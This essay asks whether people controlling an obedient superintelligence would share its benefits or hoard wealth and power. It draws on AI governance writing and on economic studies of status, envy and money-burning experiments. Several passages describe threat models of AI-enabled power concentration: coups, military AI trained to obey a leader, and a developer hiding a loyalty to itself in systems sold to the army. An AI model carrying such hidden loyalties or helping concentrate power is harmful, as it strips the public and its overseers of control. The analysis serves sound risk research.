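# Greed, rank and the control of superintelligence: whether people who held it would share or hoard

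## The question and the argument in outline

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task, including science, engineering, strategy and persuasion. Several companies are trying to build one. Much of the worry is that nobody will be able to control it. A different worry arises if control works and the system does what one person or a small group tells it to do, because what happens to everyone else then depends on what those people want.

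People who controlled a superintelligence could afford to be generous. It could do most of the world's work and multiply its output, and the larger the total grows, the smaller the share needed to keep everyone in comfort. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calculates in *Open Thread 415* that if the economy grows a hundredfold, redistributing 1% of wealth would keep people without savings as well off as they are today. If it grows a millionfold, 0.0001% would be enough. Someone who kept 99% in the millionfold case would still give away ten thousand times all the wealth in the world today.

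The fear that people who controlled superintelligence would hoard its benefits rests on an observation about human motives. People often want to have more than others, as well as more than they have now. Giving can reduce the giver's superiority over the people who receive the gift even when it leaves the giver just as comfortable, and economic growth cannot make everyone better off than everyone else.

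### Obedient AI and concentration of power

An obedient AI does what its controller tells it. The controller is a person or small group, such as a chief executive, a president or a company's board. The main alternative is an AI that acts on its own moral values and would refuse a cruel order from anyone. Engineers could also build something in between. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for 80,000 Hours' careers guide, the researcher Rose Hadshar suggests training AI systems to follow the law and checking that they will not help anyone seize power.

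A controller's motives matter most with an obedient AI, since it won't refuse orders on moral grounds. But motives also matter with a moral AI, because its builders first have to choose to make it moral. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, describes how that choice arises. Any project that builds a superintelligence has to decide what the system will answer to, whether a chain of command or a written constitution. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say, including on what unclear passages mean and on any change to the text. If superintelligent labour quickly comes to make up 99% or more of the economy, that board will for a period decide what happens next for the world. The board might give the power back, by publishing the model or passing it to political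 leaders, but that would be its own decision. On this account, an AI will have good values only if the people who could make it obedient to themselves choose not to.

Concentration of power here means a state in which one person or a few can decide what happens to everyone else, and no one can stop or remove them. The world today is not close to this. According to Hadshar, no country accounts for more than a quarter of world output, no company accounts for even 1%, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. Even a successful coup in the most powerful country would not concentrate power to this degree, because no single government now makes all the world's important decisions. Hadshar treats such a coup as one possible step towards that concentration.

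### Why control could fall to a few people

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, costs a great deal to build and run. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion on capital in 2026, nearly three times what they spent in 2024 (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). The forecasts collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) range from $135–145 billion for Meta to $220 billion for Amazon. To match even the smallest of those budgets, a newcomer would need more than $130 billion in a single year. Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on the industry, estimates that the same four companies and Oracle owned the chips that supplied 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

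However, a company can own many chips without controlling the best AI. Epoch AI also finds that a lot of AI computing power lies outside the top laboratories, though Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole, and the leading laboratories may hold a much larger share within a few years. The five companies have shareholders, regulators and many thousands of employees, so high costs can explain why few organisations would build a superintelligence, but not why so few individuals would end up in charge of it.

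A growing lead could further reduce the number of organisations in competition. Once AI systems can do AI research as well as human scientists, each generation could speed up work on the next, a feedback loop that researchers call an intelligence explosion. Delays that look harmless at today's pace could then become decisive. For illustration, if capability doubles every year, a rival six months behind has about 70% of the leader's capability. If it doubles every month, that rival has less than 2%.

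Wealth might follow the same course. Hadshar describes how a company or country with a lasting monopoly on the best AI could outgrow the rest of the world combined. An actor that starts with 1% of world output and doubles its own every year, while everyone else grows at 3%, passes 99% in about fourteen years. She adds that many complications make this less likely than the calculation suggests. Space could remove one limit on growth, since the sun gives off roughly a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Forethought points out that whoever claimed those resources first might turn a temporary technical lead into a permanent material one without any military action.

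Control of superintelligence could pass from organisations to individuals if AI replaces the people those organisations depend on. Rulers have always needed workers to tax, officials to carry out orders and soldiers to enforce them, and all of these could refuse. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Anyone who leads that many people has to persuade them that the work is good, or at least tolerable, but would not have to persuade a workforce of obedient AI systems.

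Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours applies this argument to the state. Democratic governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people produce more, pay more tax and rebel less. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, that reason would disappear, even if elections continued. Officials might also train military AI to obey a head of state rather than the law. A developer might hide a loyalty to itself in the systems it sells to the army, or a hostile power with a large lead in hacking might take those systems over. Once the economy and the army ran on machines, strikes and uprisings would no longer hurt the people at the top. A dictator's death might not end the regime either, since AI systems could go on pursuing the dictator's aims.

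Hadshar thinks the danger is far from inevitable. AI may speed up AI research only a little, in which case slower developers would catch up and competition would put strong models in many hands. Voters, the press and most of today's powerful people stand to lose if one small group wins, and they will resist if they can tell what is going on. Someone planning a coup might also hesitate to rely on an AI that could turn on them. She still considers the danger likely enough to be one of the world's most pressing problems.

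### Hoarding wealth and hoarding control

A controller could share money but keep power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar sketched an America in which the candidate who offers voters the best material benefits wins, and people go along with it because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs, out of public view, decides foreign policy and investments and shapes what the public hears and believes. A founder could also do the reverse, handing control of an AI to an elected parliament while keeping every share in the company.

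Whoever controlled superintelligence could share wealth more easily than power. They would hardly notice giving away 1% of an immense fortune, but giving other people a real veto would mean losing something that growth cannot replace, because two parties cannot both have the final say. Their willingness to pay for everyone's comfort is therefore weak evidence that they would give up command.

Alexander accepts much of this. His figures concern poverty, and he calls coups by AI executives and rule by a tiny oligarchy serious concerns, though he thinks they bear more on freedom, democracy and inequality than on whether any given reader ends up poor. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, which defends a government monopoly on superintelligence, also relies on abundance when it suggests that most people might end up all right even under an extreme dictatorship.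 Even if they did, they would stay rich only as long as the dictator wished.

### The argument for hoarding

The case that a controller would hoard has five premises.

1. A few people could come to control superintelligence, or to own most of the wealth it produces.
2. People care about their relative position, meaning how much they have compared with others, as well as about how much they have.
3. The people likely to gain control care about relative position at least as much as everyone else does.
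4. Neither abundance nor secure power (power that its holder cannot lose and need not defend) would remove the motive.
5. Nothing outside the controller would force them to share.

If all five hold, most people would end up dependent on the controller's favour, excluded from the best the new technology offers, or worse.

Caring about position does not necessarily lead to hoarding. Someone who controlled superintelligence and had a million times as much wealth as everyone else combined could make all of them ten times richer and still have about a hundred thousand times their combined wealth. The controller would still rank first. Wanting to rank first is therefore no reason to refuse such a gift, but wanting the widest possible ratio is, and wanting others to submit may be. Whether greed would lead to hoarding thus depends largely on which of these motives people mean by "greed".

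It is uncertain whether the eventual controller would have a good or bad character. Hadshar thinks it quite likely that people willing to seize power would have other bad traits, but she allows that someone might take it reluctantly, to end a reckless race, and then try to improve the world. She also concedes that a ruler who was sure of keeping power forever would have no rational need to torture dissidents or restrict speech, though spite and fanaticism would remain as motives.

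Outside pressure to share is likely to be strongest before anyone has won the race for superintelligence. Forethought argues that the leader in that race should want to promise others a share in return for their cooperation, because a certain 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. On average, the two options yield the same amount. The certain share is better only for someone who values the last fifth less than the earlier ones, as people generally do with food, houses and most other things that money buys. A leader who wants to have no equals may care most about the last fifth. The leader would also have to keep the promise after winning, when the others may have nothing left to bargain with.

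A reader can find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion. If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. They are probably not independent, though, because the people who fight hardest for control may well be those whose desire to stand above others fades least. A flaw in the argument also wouldn't show that a controller would be safe. A ruler with no interest in rank could still neglect people out of indifference, or impose a creed on them in the belief that it was good for them.

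### Two opposed views

Seth Herd, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, argues that most people wish others more good than harm, and that a superintelligence would let its ruler act on that wish while giving up almost nothing. He also thinks a ruler with nothing to fear would probably become kinder over time. Alexander reaches a similar conclusion about wealth, based on abundance. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he jokes that the worst an ordinary person should expect under the oligarchs is to own a moon.

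The LessWrong writer cousin_it draws the opposite lesson from history, that subjects have usually fared worse under rulers with more power and less accountability. A ruler who did not need subjects at all, he argues, could replace them with creatures the ruler preferred. If several such rulers competed, he adds, the winners would most likely be those who spent least on ordinary people.

Herd and cousin_it would prefer that nobody built a superintelligence for now, or that its builders gave it good values of its own. They disagree about what to do if obedient AI is built anyway. Herd would want very few people to control it, fearing what many rival owners could do with new weapons. cousin_it would distribute it widely so that ordinary people keep some means to resist.

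## Greed, rank, domination and security as different motives

People who call the powerful greedy may mean that the powerful want a great deal, want more than anyone else has, enjoy being obeyed, or fear losing what they hold. We can help separate these motives by imagining that the person who controls a superintelligence could make everyone else better off while giving up almost nothing, and asking which motives would still lead that person to refuse to share wealth, and which would lead them to refuse to share power over the AI.

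### Satiable and unbounded wants

The economist John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into two classes in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours' situation, but they feel relative needs only if satisfying them brings a sense of superiority. He thought growth might satisfy the absolute needs within a hundred years, after which people would rather spend their energy on something other than getting richer. Relative needs, he wrote, "may indeed be insatiable", because they rise with everyone's standard of living.

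Most of Keynes's absolute needs are satiable wants, which extra resources soon stop helping to satisfy. A second dinner adds little to the first. But people can also have unbounded wants, for which each extra unit of resources helps about as much as the last. These need not involve comparison with others. Someone might want to live as long as possible, or to fill as much of space as possible with works of art.

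Readers of a widely discussed essay disagreed about how much unbounded wants would matter after AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly everything people can do). The blogger L Rudolf L (2024) argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that once AI could replace human workers, money would buy results more easily than ever, and people without money would have little power. One reader commented that a planet would then add less to its owner's comfort than a house does today, and that a person could do little with a whole planet that they couldn't do with half of one. Another replied that the other half would matter if it paid for twice as long a life, since staying alive uses energy. The first reader agreed, but only for people who valued their millionth year of life about as much as their first, and only if wealth rather than a legal right determined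 how long people lived.

A third reader assumed that every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. On that assumption, the owner of a galaxy would gain as much from a second galaxy as someone who spends $1,000 a day would gain from spending $2,000, and might try just as hard to get it. Others doubted this, because most people think that going from $10,000 a year to $20,000 improves a life far more than going from $1 billion to $2 billion. But that judgement is based on what money can buy now. In 1990 no sum could buy an iPhone, and one commenter expects that people will eventually be able to buy intelligence, energy and a happier temperament. On this view, a billionaire might give up an entire fortune to become four times as intelligent and twice as energetic.

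Rudolf agreed that abundance would probably meet people's material needs, as long as humans kept control of AI and something still restrained despots. He later complained that readers had mostly discussed savings and inequality, when his main subject was the influence people lose once nobody needs their work. His complaint is fair, because the dispute over planets concerns how much wealth a rich person would want to keep, and even someone whose wants could be fully satisfied could leave everyone else without a say.

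Some people accumulate wealth without wanting to use it. Keynes distinguished the love of money as a possession from the love of money as a means to enjoyment, and he expected a rich society to regard the first as something like a mental illness. To illustrate how people put off enjoyment forever, he quoted a scene from Lewis Carroll's *Sylvie and Bruno* in which a professor owes his tailor two thousand pounds and offers to pay four thousand if the tailor will wait another year. The tailor agrees, as he does every year, and will never see the money. A controller whose fortune doubled every year could postpone generosity in the same way, each time for the apparently good reason that waiting another year would double the gift.

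### Positional goods and wasteful competition

The economist Thorstein Veblen gave an early account of wants that growth cannot satisfy in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). He is best known for describing conspicuous consumption, which means buying expensive things to show that one can afford them. He thought that a community might one day produce enough for everyone's comfort, but that no increase in its wealth could satisfy each member's wish to own more than the rest.

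The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), though he never defined it clearly. The philosopher Tyssedal concludes in *What is a positional good?* (2025) that Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply can barely be increased, if at all, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. For example, nobody can produce more paintings by Old Masters, and status symbols lose their appeal when more people own them. An undiscovered beach stops being one when enough tourists arrive, even if they came for the scenery rather than for prestige.

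Hirsch counted leadership as a positional good because he thought people enjoyed it less when they shared it. In his chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, he argued that no amount of economic growth could satisfy desires for distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership. The final say over a superintelligence would be a positional good of this kind.

The economist Robert Frank (2004) uses the term more narrowly. In *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, he defines a positional good as one whose usefulness depends on how it compares with others of the same kind. Here the term has a similar meaning: a good whose value to its owner depends on others having less of it. A Rembrandt, however rare, is not a positional good in this sense for an owner who loves it only for its beauty, because that owner would lose nothing if other people had equally beautiful paintings.

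Frank's simplest example of waste is a suit for a job interview. If one candidate buys an expensive suit, the others look worse by comparison and have a reason to buy one too. Once they all do, everyone has the same chance of getting the job as before, but less money. Hirsch described a similar process in education. When more people compete for the same number of leadership jobs, they study longer for positions that used to require less.

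Frank thinks contests of this kind can spread through a whole society in what he calls an expenditure cascade. When the richest people build larger mansions, those just below them come to see a larger house as normal and build one too, and so on down the scale. In the United States, the median newly built house grew from 1,500 square feet in 1970 to more than 2,300 in 2000, although the median family's real income hardly changed. Frank and two colleagues also compared 181 American school districts by the ratio of a 95th-percentile family's earnings to the median family's. Where this ratio was one unit higher, the median house cost about $38,000 more, after they allowed for median income, the share of retired residents and spending on schools.

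Danville, Indiana, and Mount Vernon, Illinois, are two small cities in the data. The median house cost twice as much in Danville, although the median income there was $10,000 lower. Families near the top earned 4.6 times the median in Danville and twice the median in Mount Vernon. However, Danville is a short drive from Indianapolis, and Mount Vernon has no large city nearby. The regression did not control for location, so some of the apparent cascade may be the cost of living near a large city.

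Frank (2005) argues in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* that comparison leads to waste because people compare some things more than others. Families compare houses more than free time, so they work longer hours to pay for a bigger house. Their neighbours do the same, and few of them end up ahead. If families compared free time as much as houses, they could not improve their standing by giving up one for the other.

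Frank proposes a higher tax on top incomes. His critics Kashdan and Klein doubt that leisure and government activity are much less positional than the spending he wants to discourage. If they are right about government, making mansions more expensive could lead some ambitious people to compete for public office instead, where their rivalry might do more harm.

Frank stresses that people can compete for position without envy, as a means to something else. A job candidate wants the job, and parents who stretch their budget for a house often want the school that comes with it. Someone who controlled superintelligence, could buy anything money can buy, and could not be threatened by anyone would no longer need position as a means, and would care about staying ahead only if they valued it for its own sake.

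People also tend to compare themselves with others like them. Frank quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that beggars envy more successful beggars, not millionaires. Someone who controlled superintelligence might likewise compare themselves with other billionaires or heads of state, and hardly mind whether ordinary people had become rich.

### A gift that costs almost nothing

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A controller holds x = 1,000,000 units of wealth, and everyone else together holds y = 1, divided equally. By spending 0.1% of x, the controller can raise y to 1,000, which makes every other person a thousand times richer. Suppose that the controller's satisfaction equals

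ln x + (b − g) ln y

where ln is the natural logarithm, b is the weight that the controller gives to others' good, and g is the weight given to their being worse off. The difference, b − g, is the controller's net regard for others. The logarithms mean that every doubling of wealth counts equally, as the reader with the galaxies assumed.

The gift lowers ln x by about 0.001 and raises ln y by about 6.9. The controller therefore prefers to give if 6.9 × (b − g) is greater than 0.001, or when net regard exceeds about 0.00015. A person just above that threshold still gives, despite caring nearly seven thousand times as much about doubling their own wealth as about doubling everyone else's. If the same gift cost a tenth of the fortune, net regard would have to be about 0.015, and if it cost half, about 0.1. As the cost approaches zero, the net regard required also approaches zero, and in the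 limit only its sign matters.

A controller with negative net regard would keep the money and also pay to stop somebody else from making the gift. If b − g were −0.01, the controller would pay nearly 7% of the fortune to stop it.

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) makes a related argument about generosity in a very rich world. Its example is a planner who cares mostly about people's desire for meat and only a little about animals. In a poor society, this planner might allow factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. Once the society is rich enough, even slight concern for animals leads the planner to discourage factory farming. A planner with no concern for animals would never do so. Similarly, it may hardly matter whether an immensely rich state gives away 0.1% or 10% of its output, as long as it gives something. The paper calls this minimal generosity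 "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for very small quantities.

The argument from abundance covers values that people object to mainly because of the cost. Disliking other people's gains is a different objection, and cheaper gifts do not overcome it. A controller could feel some goodwill towards others and a slightly stronger wish to see them stay poor. Growth would reduce the price of a gift to that controller without making them want to give it. This is the argument's main weakness. It works for rich people who are largely indifferent to others only if they have at least a trace of kindness, and it fails for people whose ill will is stronger than their kindness.

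A single number for net regard is also a simplification, because people feel differently about different groups. A controller could be fond of most of humanity but hate one nation or political movement, and make everyone rich except its members.

Unbounded wants are another difficulty for the formula, which treats the loss of a thousandth of a fortune as trivial at any scale. That is reasonable if the money would otherwise have paid for slightly more comfort. But if the fortune would buy a million years of life, and the controller values each year equally, the gift would mean giving up a thousand years. Someone who wanted to fill the galaxy with monuments, or with happy beings, might also think the gift a large sacrifice. These people could refuse without wishing anyone harm, and they would need much more goodwill than the formula suggests before they gave.

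### Rank, gap and ratio

Wanting to be superior can mean wanting to rank first, wanting a large gap, or wanting a high ratio. After the gift in the example, the controller has 999,000 units and everyone else together has 1,000. The controller still ranks first, so the wish to rank first is again no reason to refuse. A controller who cares about the gap loses little, because it falls from 999,999 to 998,000, or by about 0.2%, and a little goodwill could make up for that. But the ratio falls from a million to 999. Someone who wanted to be a million times as rich as the rest of humanity combined would refuse the gift even if it took nothing from their own holdings.

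These preferences are hard to tell apart in ordinary life because someone who gets ahead usually improves their rank, gap and ratio together. Frank asks people to choose between earning $110,000 while others earn $200,000 and earning $100,000 while others earn $85,000. A substantial proportion prefer the lower income. They may want to be above the average, or to avoid being far below it, and neither preference would lead a controller to refuse the gift. So evidence that people care about relative position doesn't show that they would hoard.

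A controller who wants to be first has a reason not to share command, since anyone who accepts a binding vote by others no longer ranks first in power.

### Envy and spite

Envy is distress at what other people have and one lacks. The richest person in the world can't envy anyone's wealth, though they might envy someone who was more loved or admired. A well-known formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt starts with a person's own payoff, then subtracts one penalty for each unit by which they are behind someone else and another for each unit by which they are ahead. A controller who is ahead of everyone would never incur the first penalty, and the second would give them a reason to share. To describe someone who enjoys being ahead, the formula would need a bonus in place of the second penalty.

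Spite is the wish to see others worse off for its own sake. *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite* (Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová, 2025) tested for it by letting 300 students destroy other people's money at no cost to themselves. In one part, two students each received 60 Czech crowns, and each decided whether to destroy 30 of the other's crowns without knowing the other's choice. In another, students made one decision for the case where their partner had chosen to destroy money and one for the case where the partner had not. In the last part, each student received 30 crowns and could destroy money belonging to someone who had 60 and could not act.

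Each student's combination of choices points to a motive. Only 1.7% burned money every time, as a spiteful person would, while 45.3% never did, as a kind person would. Another 45% acted from reciprocity, leaving the stranger alone but burning a partner's money if the partner had burned theirs. Another 6% acted from a dislike of inequality, burning the richer stranger's money to make the amounts equal.

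The experiment resembles the nearly free gift because selfish people had no financial reason to choose either way, so even a slight feeling towards the other person could decide their choice. But students with a few coins at stake are a poor guide to how someone who controls a superintelligence would behave, and declining to destroy money is easier than giving it away. The design also groups people who enjoy harming others with people who want to finish ahead. The controller in the example might want to finish ahead and still make the gift, because they would be ahead even after making it.

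Much of the destruction in such experiments may come from people who expect an attack. When the students chose simultaneously, someone who would never have harmed a peaceful partner could still burn that partner's money out of suspicion. A controller might harm the rest of humanity for the same reason.

### Domination and fear

A person with a dominance motive wants others to submit, which requires them to be dependent or afraid. Someone who controlled superintelligence could make people dependent by paying everyone a generous income and reserving the right to stop it, since people who rely on an income have a reason to obey whoever pays it. The controller might also refuse to let people own land, company shares or AI systems that could support them without that income. Everyone could still become a thousand times richer, so even a ruler who wanted to dominate people more than to help them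 might pass a test that measured only wealth.

Bostrom and colleagues suspect that most people want only a modest amount of power. They think most would rather be certain of power over their own life than accept a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of no power. Someone who controlled a superintelligence and felt this way would lose little by letting others run their own lives. However, the comparison is about typical people, who have never had the chance to rule the world, and about the power to run a life, so we can't infer from it whether someone who already controlled a superintelligence would let others vote on what it did. A ruler might let everyone choose their own work, religion and friends and still make every decision about the AI.

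Fear could lead even a controller with no wish to dominate to keep those decisions. Other people with superintelligent systems might use them to build weapons or seize control. A frightened controller might share food, housing and medicine freely, partly because contented people have less reason to rebel, but withhold AI, computing power and anything else that could help in an attack. The same fear could limit gifts of money beyond a certain point, because people who had become a thousand times richer might buy or build what the controller had withheld.

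A frightened controller and a domineering one might look much the same from outside, since both would supply people's needs and keep the AI to themselves. But reliable protection against attack would remove the frightened controller's reason for keeping others weak, while a controller who enjoyed their submission would still want them weak.

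## How much ordinary people care about relative position

Economists have studied concern for relative position by asking people to choose between imaginary societies, by measuring how people's happiness varies with their neighbours' incomes, and by letting volunteers pay to destroy one another's money. Nearly all the subjects were students or members of the public with no experience of controlling anything like a superintelligence, but the results can still show how common the relevant motives are and which situations bring them out.

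### Choices between imaginary societies

Solnick and Hemenway gave 12 questions to 257 staff, teachers and students at Harvard's School of Public Health for *Is more always better?* (1998), a survey that many later researchers have copied. In one question, which appears in Harvard Magazine's *Mansion on the Wrong Side of Town*, people chose between earning $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both worlds. Forty-eight percent chose the first option, which would give them half as much income but put them ahead of everyone else.

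Position mattered much less for holidays. Some 85% chose more weeks off for themselves, even though others would have more still. *Mea Culpa*, an Overcoming Bias blog post that summarises several such surveys, reports that position mattered most for things like physical attractiveness and intelligence, and that people cared more about it when they chose for their children. They also cared about their share of a supervisor's praise. Hemenway's explanation was that people would like to be praised once and then never hear the boss praise anyone else.

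Answers to this question, like answers to Frank's similar one, don't show whether people want to be ahead or want to avoid being behind. In a question closer to a controller's choice, respondents would earn $1 million a year in both worlds and choose whether other people earn $25,000 or $200,000.

Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, put similar questions to 1,552 people in Germany and let them answer that they had no preference. For income, the choice was between €3,000 a month while others received €2,000, and €4,000 while others received €6,000. Only 32.8% chose the lower income, although it meant giving up a quarter of their money rather than half. The broader sample and the option of having no preference may both have reduced the share. Just 16.4% preferred to owe more money as long as others owed even more. For a child's IQ, however, more people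 chose the option that ranked the child above others than chose the alternative.

To check whether these answers came from comparison, the German researchers also asked people how much they compared themselves with others. Each extra point on a seven-point scale went with a 3.7-percentage-point higher chance of choosing the lower income that put them ahead. People who were more satisfied with their own income were also slightly more likely to make that choice, once the researchers allowed for other attitudes. This might mean that people care more about rank once they have enough, but the evidence is weak because household income made no clear difference.

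People may want to be richer than others for private satisfaction, or because they want others to know. Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, call these motives self-image and social image, and designed choices to separate them. They recruited 4,934 Americans for five experiments, two of them about income. In those two, each option specified a person's income, the country's average income, and what others believed the person's income to be. Because the researchers worried that people would give answers that made them look good, they asked participants in the main experiment to predict what most others would choose, and paid them for correct predictions.

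On average, the answers implied that people would give up 0.16% of their income to lower the national average by 1%, and 0.26% to make others think they were 1% richer. Self-image was at most 19% as important as social image, and the best estimate was that it did not matter. If that is right, someone who controlled a superintelligence would lose little by being generous, because everyone would still know who was richest, and a gift to the whole world would make that more widely known.

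The same estimates are alarming if taken literally, but there are good reasons not to do so. The researchers' equation has the same form as the one for the controller's nearly free gift, and it gives the average person a net regard for others of about −0.16. A controller with that value would give up 68% of the fortune to stop everyone else from becoming a thousand times richer. However, the incomes in the survey ran only from $10,000 to $60,000, and the equation assumes that a rise in other people's income bothers someone far ahead of them as much as someone behind. The average also combines opposite preferences, since an estimated 58.6% of people preferred a lower average income, while 41.4% preferred a higher one, perhaps because richer neighbours can pay for better public services.

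Answers also depend on how researchers ask. When Bottan and colleagues asked a separate group directly what they themselves would choose, people preferred others to think them poorer, and their dislike of a higher average income was too weak to distinguish from chance. The researchers think this group was hiding a taste for status. People in the main experiment may also have overestimated how vain others are. Bottan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that most people consider their own concern for status minor compared with everyone else's.

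Some respondents may not believe that prices would stay the same. Houses usually cost more where people earn more, so a person might choose the poorer society just to afford a house. Bottan and colleagues told participants that prices were fixed, but about 31% got at least two of the three comprehension questions wrong on their first attempt. The researchers then explained the right answers. Greene and Nelson (2007), in *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?*, conclude from extensive surveys that the answers depend on how the survey is built and how much respondents know. They think people's actual decisions show an interest in real income, not relative income. Bottan and colleagues cite contrary evidence that people who move house are more likely to choose areas with lower average incomes, and that some customers pay extra for a credit card that signals wealth to their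 acquaintances.

### Happiness and neighbours' incomes

Studies of happiness use people's actual circumstances rather than imaginary choices. *Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer, 2004) compared how happy Americans said they were in 1987–88 and 1992–94 with average earnings in their local areas, each of which had about 150,000 inhabitants. In its simplest calculation, doubling a household's own income went with a rise in happiness of about 0.14 points on a seven-point scale. Doubling the average income in the area went with a fall of the same size, so the two effects would cancel out if everyone's income doubled.

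Luttmer concludes that comparison is the most likely cause of this pattern. Unhappy people might instead have moved to rich areas, but he found the same result when he followed individuals over time. High local earnings might also have pushed up the cost of housing, but then renters and homeowners should have reacted differently, and he found no difference between them. The effect was stronger among people who spent more time with their neighbours, and people responded mainly to the earnings of neighbours with the same level of education as themselves.

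People can feel worse when a neighbour gets richer without being willing to keep that neighbour poor. Luttmer's data also provide little evidence about people whose wealth nobody around them can match.

His results bear on a puzzle that the economist Richard Easterlin described in 1974: richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but average happiness does not seem to rise as a country grows richer. Easterlin inferred that people's happiness depends on relative income. In a 2008 review of the research, Andrew Clark, Paul Frijters and Michael Shields also proposed relative income as an explanation. But that same year, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued from a larger data set that average happiness does rise with national income. Easterlin replied that the two move together through booms and recessions but not over the long run, and economists still disagree about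 this.

If Easterlin is right, a controller who made everyone a thousand times richer might make them less happy than they expected. That would weaken one reason for giving, but the controller would not have to give up any more to do it. Growth could still help people by curing diseases or preventing early deaths, which a question about happiness may not capture.

### Paying to destroy other people's money

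Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, tested whether people would give up some of their own money to make others poorer. They put 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four whose members could not see or talk to one another. Everyone received money and could bet with it over ten rounds. Two members of each group received more than the others, only because their surnames came first in the alphabet, and everyone knew this. By the end, the favoured members had about £11 on average and the others about £6. Each person could then pay to destroy the others' money, for 2p to 25p per pound destroyed, depending on the session.

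Most participants (62.5%) paid to destroy some of the others' money, and the average participant lost nearly half of their earnings. Raising the price did not reduce the number of people who paid to destroy money, but they destroyed noticeably less when the price reached 25p.

The pattern of destruction fits several motives. Most burners destroyed at least as much of a richer person's money as of a poorer person's, as envious people would. But the members who had missed out on the alphabetical gifts were much keener to destroy gifts than betting winnings, so unfairness seems to have angered them as well. Those who had received gifts also burned money, perhaps partly out of fear. One of them, who had also won the most money at betting, wrote afterwards about expecting the others to attack and so burning their money first.

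*Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (Zizzo, 2000) describes a variant of the experiment that removed fear as a motive. All four people made their decisions, but the computer carried out only one person's, chosen at random, so nobody could protect themselves by burning first or suffer retaliation for burning. About 48% still paid to destroy money, and the favoured members were about as likely to do so as the others (47% against 49%).

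That result is worrying because people who were ahead paid to make others poorer, even though nothing threatened them. However, each favoured member shared the lead with another, and about 80% of the burners again took at least as much from the richest of the other three as from those below. Many of the favoured may therefore have been attacking their closest rival, or taking away a gift they thought nobody deserved, rather than keeping the poorest down. Someone who controlled the only superintelligence would have no such rival.

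Celse (2021), in *Disadvantageous inequalities, effort and money burning*, studied 184 people who were each paired with someone richer. Only the poorer person could act, so fear again played no part. About 35% paid to destroy some of the richer person's money. The share was 32% when chance had decided the incomes and 39% when they depended on how fast each person could click a mouse for a minute, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But those who destroyed money destroyed nearly twice as much when the incomes depended on clicking, whereas people who objected only to undeserved wealth should have destroyed less. Celse suggests that envy feels stronger to someone who has tried and lost, although a minute of clicking is a poor test of whether people respect hard work.

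Other experiments test whether some people simply enjoy doing harm. In the "joy of destruction" game, two strangers start with equal amounts on average, and each can destroy some of the other's money without gaining anything. Jeon and Mago (2026) review dozens of these experiments in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*. They cite an analysis combining many of them, in which people destroyed money about 30% of the time when they had the chance.

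Much of this is probably self-defence. In one experiment that Jeon and Mago describe, about half of the participants attacked when the other person could attack too, but only 4% did when the other person could not. In another, the rate fell from 78% to zero. In two further experiments where the other person was powerless, destruction rates were still 11% and 15.5%. Some of those people may have enjoyed the harm. Destruction was free in the experiment with the 11% rate, so others may have done it out of curiosity.

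People might hold back ill will unless they can act on it in secret. When the game was first played, 8.5% of decisions were destructive if victims could tell who was responsible, and nearly 40% if victims might blame bad luck. The designers took this as evidence that people enjoy being nasty when they can get away with it. Staněk and colleagues compared the same two conditions in an experiment with 300 students and found no significant difference, although they had a 93% chance of detecting an effect as big as one that earlier researchers had reported. Most of their students acted from reciprocity or never burned any money. Only 8.6% burned money when both partners chose at once, and fewer than a fifth of those who did were consistently spiteful.

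Circumstances also matter a great deal. Jeon and Mago report that 40% of herders in areas of southern Namibia with poor grazing destroyed money, compared with 23% in areas with better grazing. In an American experiment, people destroyed more when they learned the other person's politics, which supports the suspicion that a controller might be generous to most of humanity and cruel to an enemy. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, destruction rose from about 4% to 13% when people decided as part of a group and nobody could tell who was responsible. It fell again when members had to justify their choices to one another. A small group that controlled a superintelligence could therefore behave worse than its members would alone, especially if it voted by secret ballot.

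The laboratory itself may encourage people to destroy money. Participants whose only option is to destroy it may do so because they are bored or think the researchers expect it. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment in which destruction fell significantly once participants had something else to do. In another, 22% of participants destroyed money, but nobody did if they had hugged beforehand.

### How many people are not positional at all

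No single figure shows how many people care about relative position, because that depends on what they are comparing and what they would have to give up. On income, 52% of the Harvard respondents and 67% of the Germans did not choose the positional option, though some of those Germans had no preference. Bottan and colleagues' estimate that 41.4% of Americans prefer a higher average income is probably a better guide to how many people have no net wish for others to be poorer. In the laboratory, 37.5% of Zizzo and Oswald's subjects refused to burn other people's money, as did about half of those in Zizzo's variant and 65% of Celse's.

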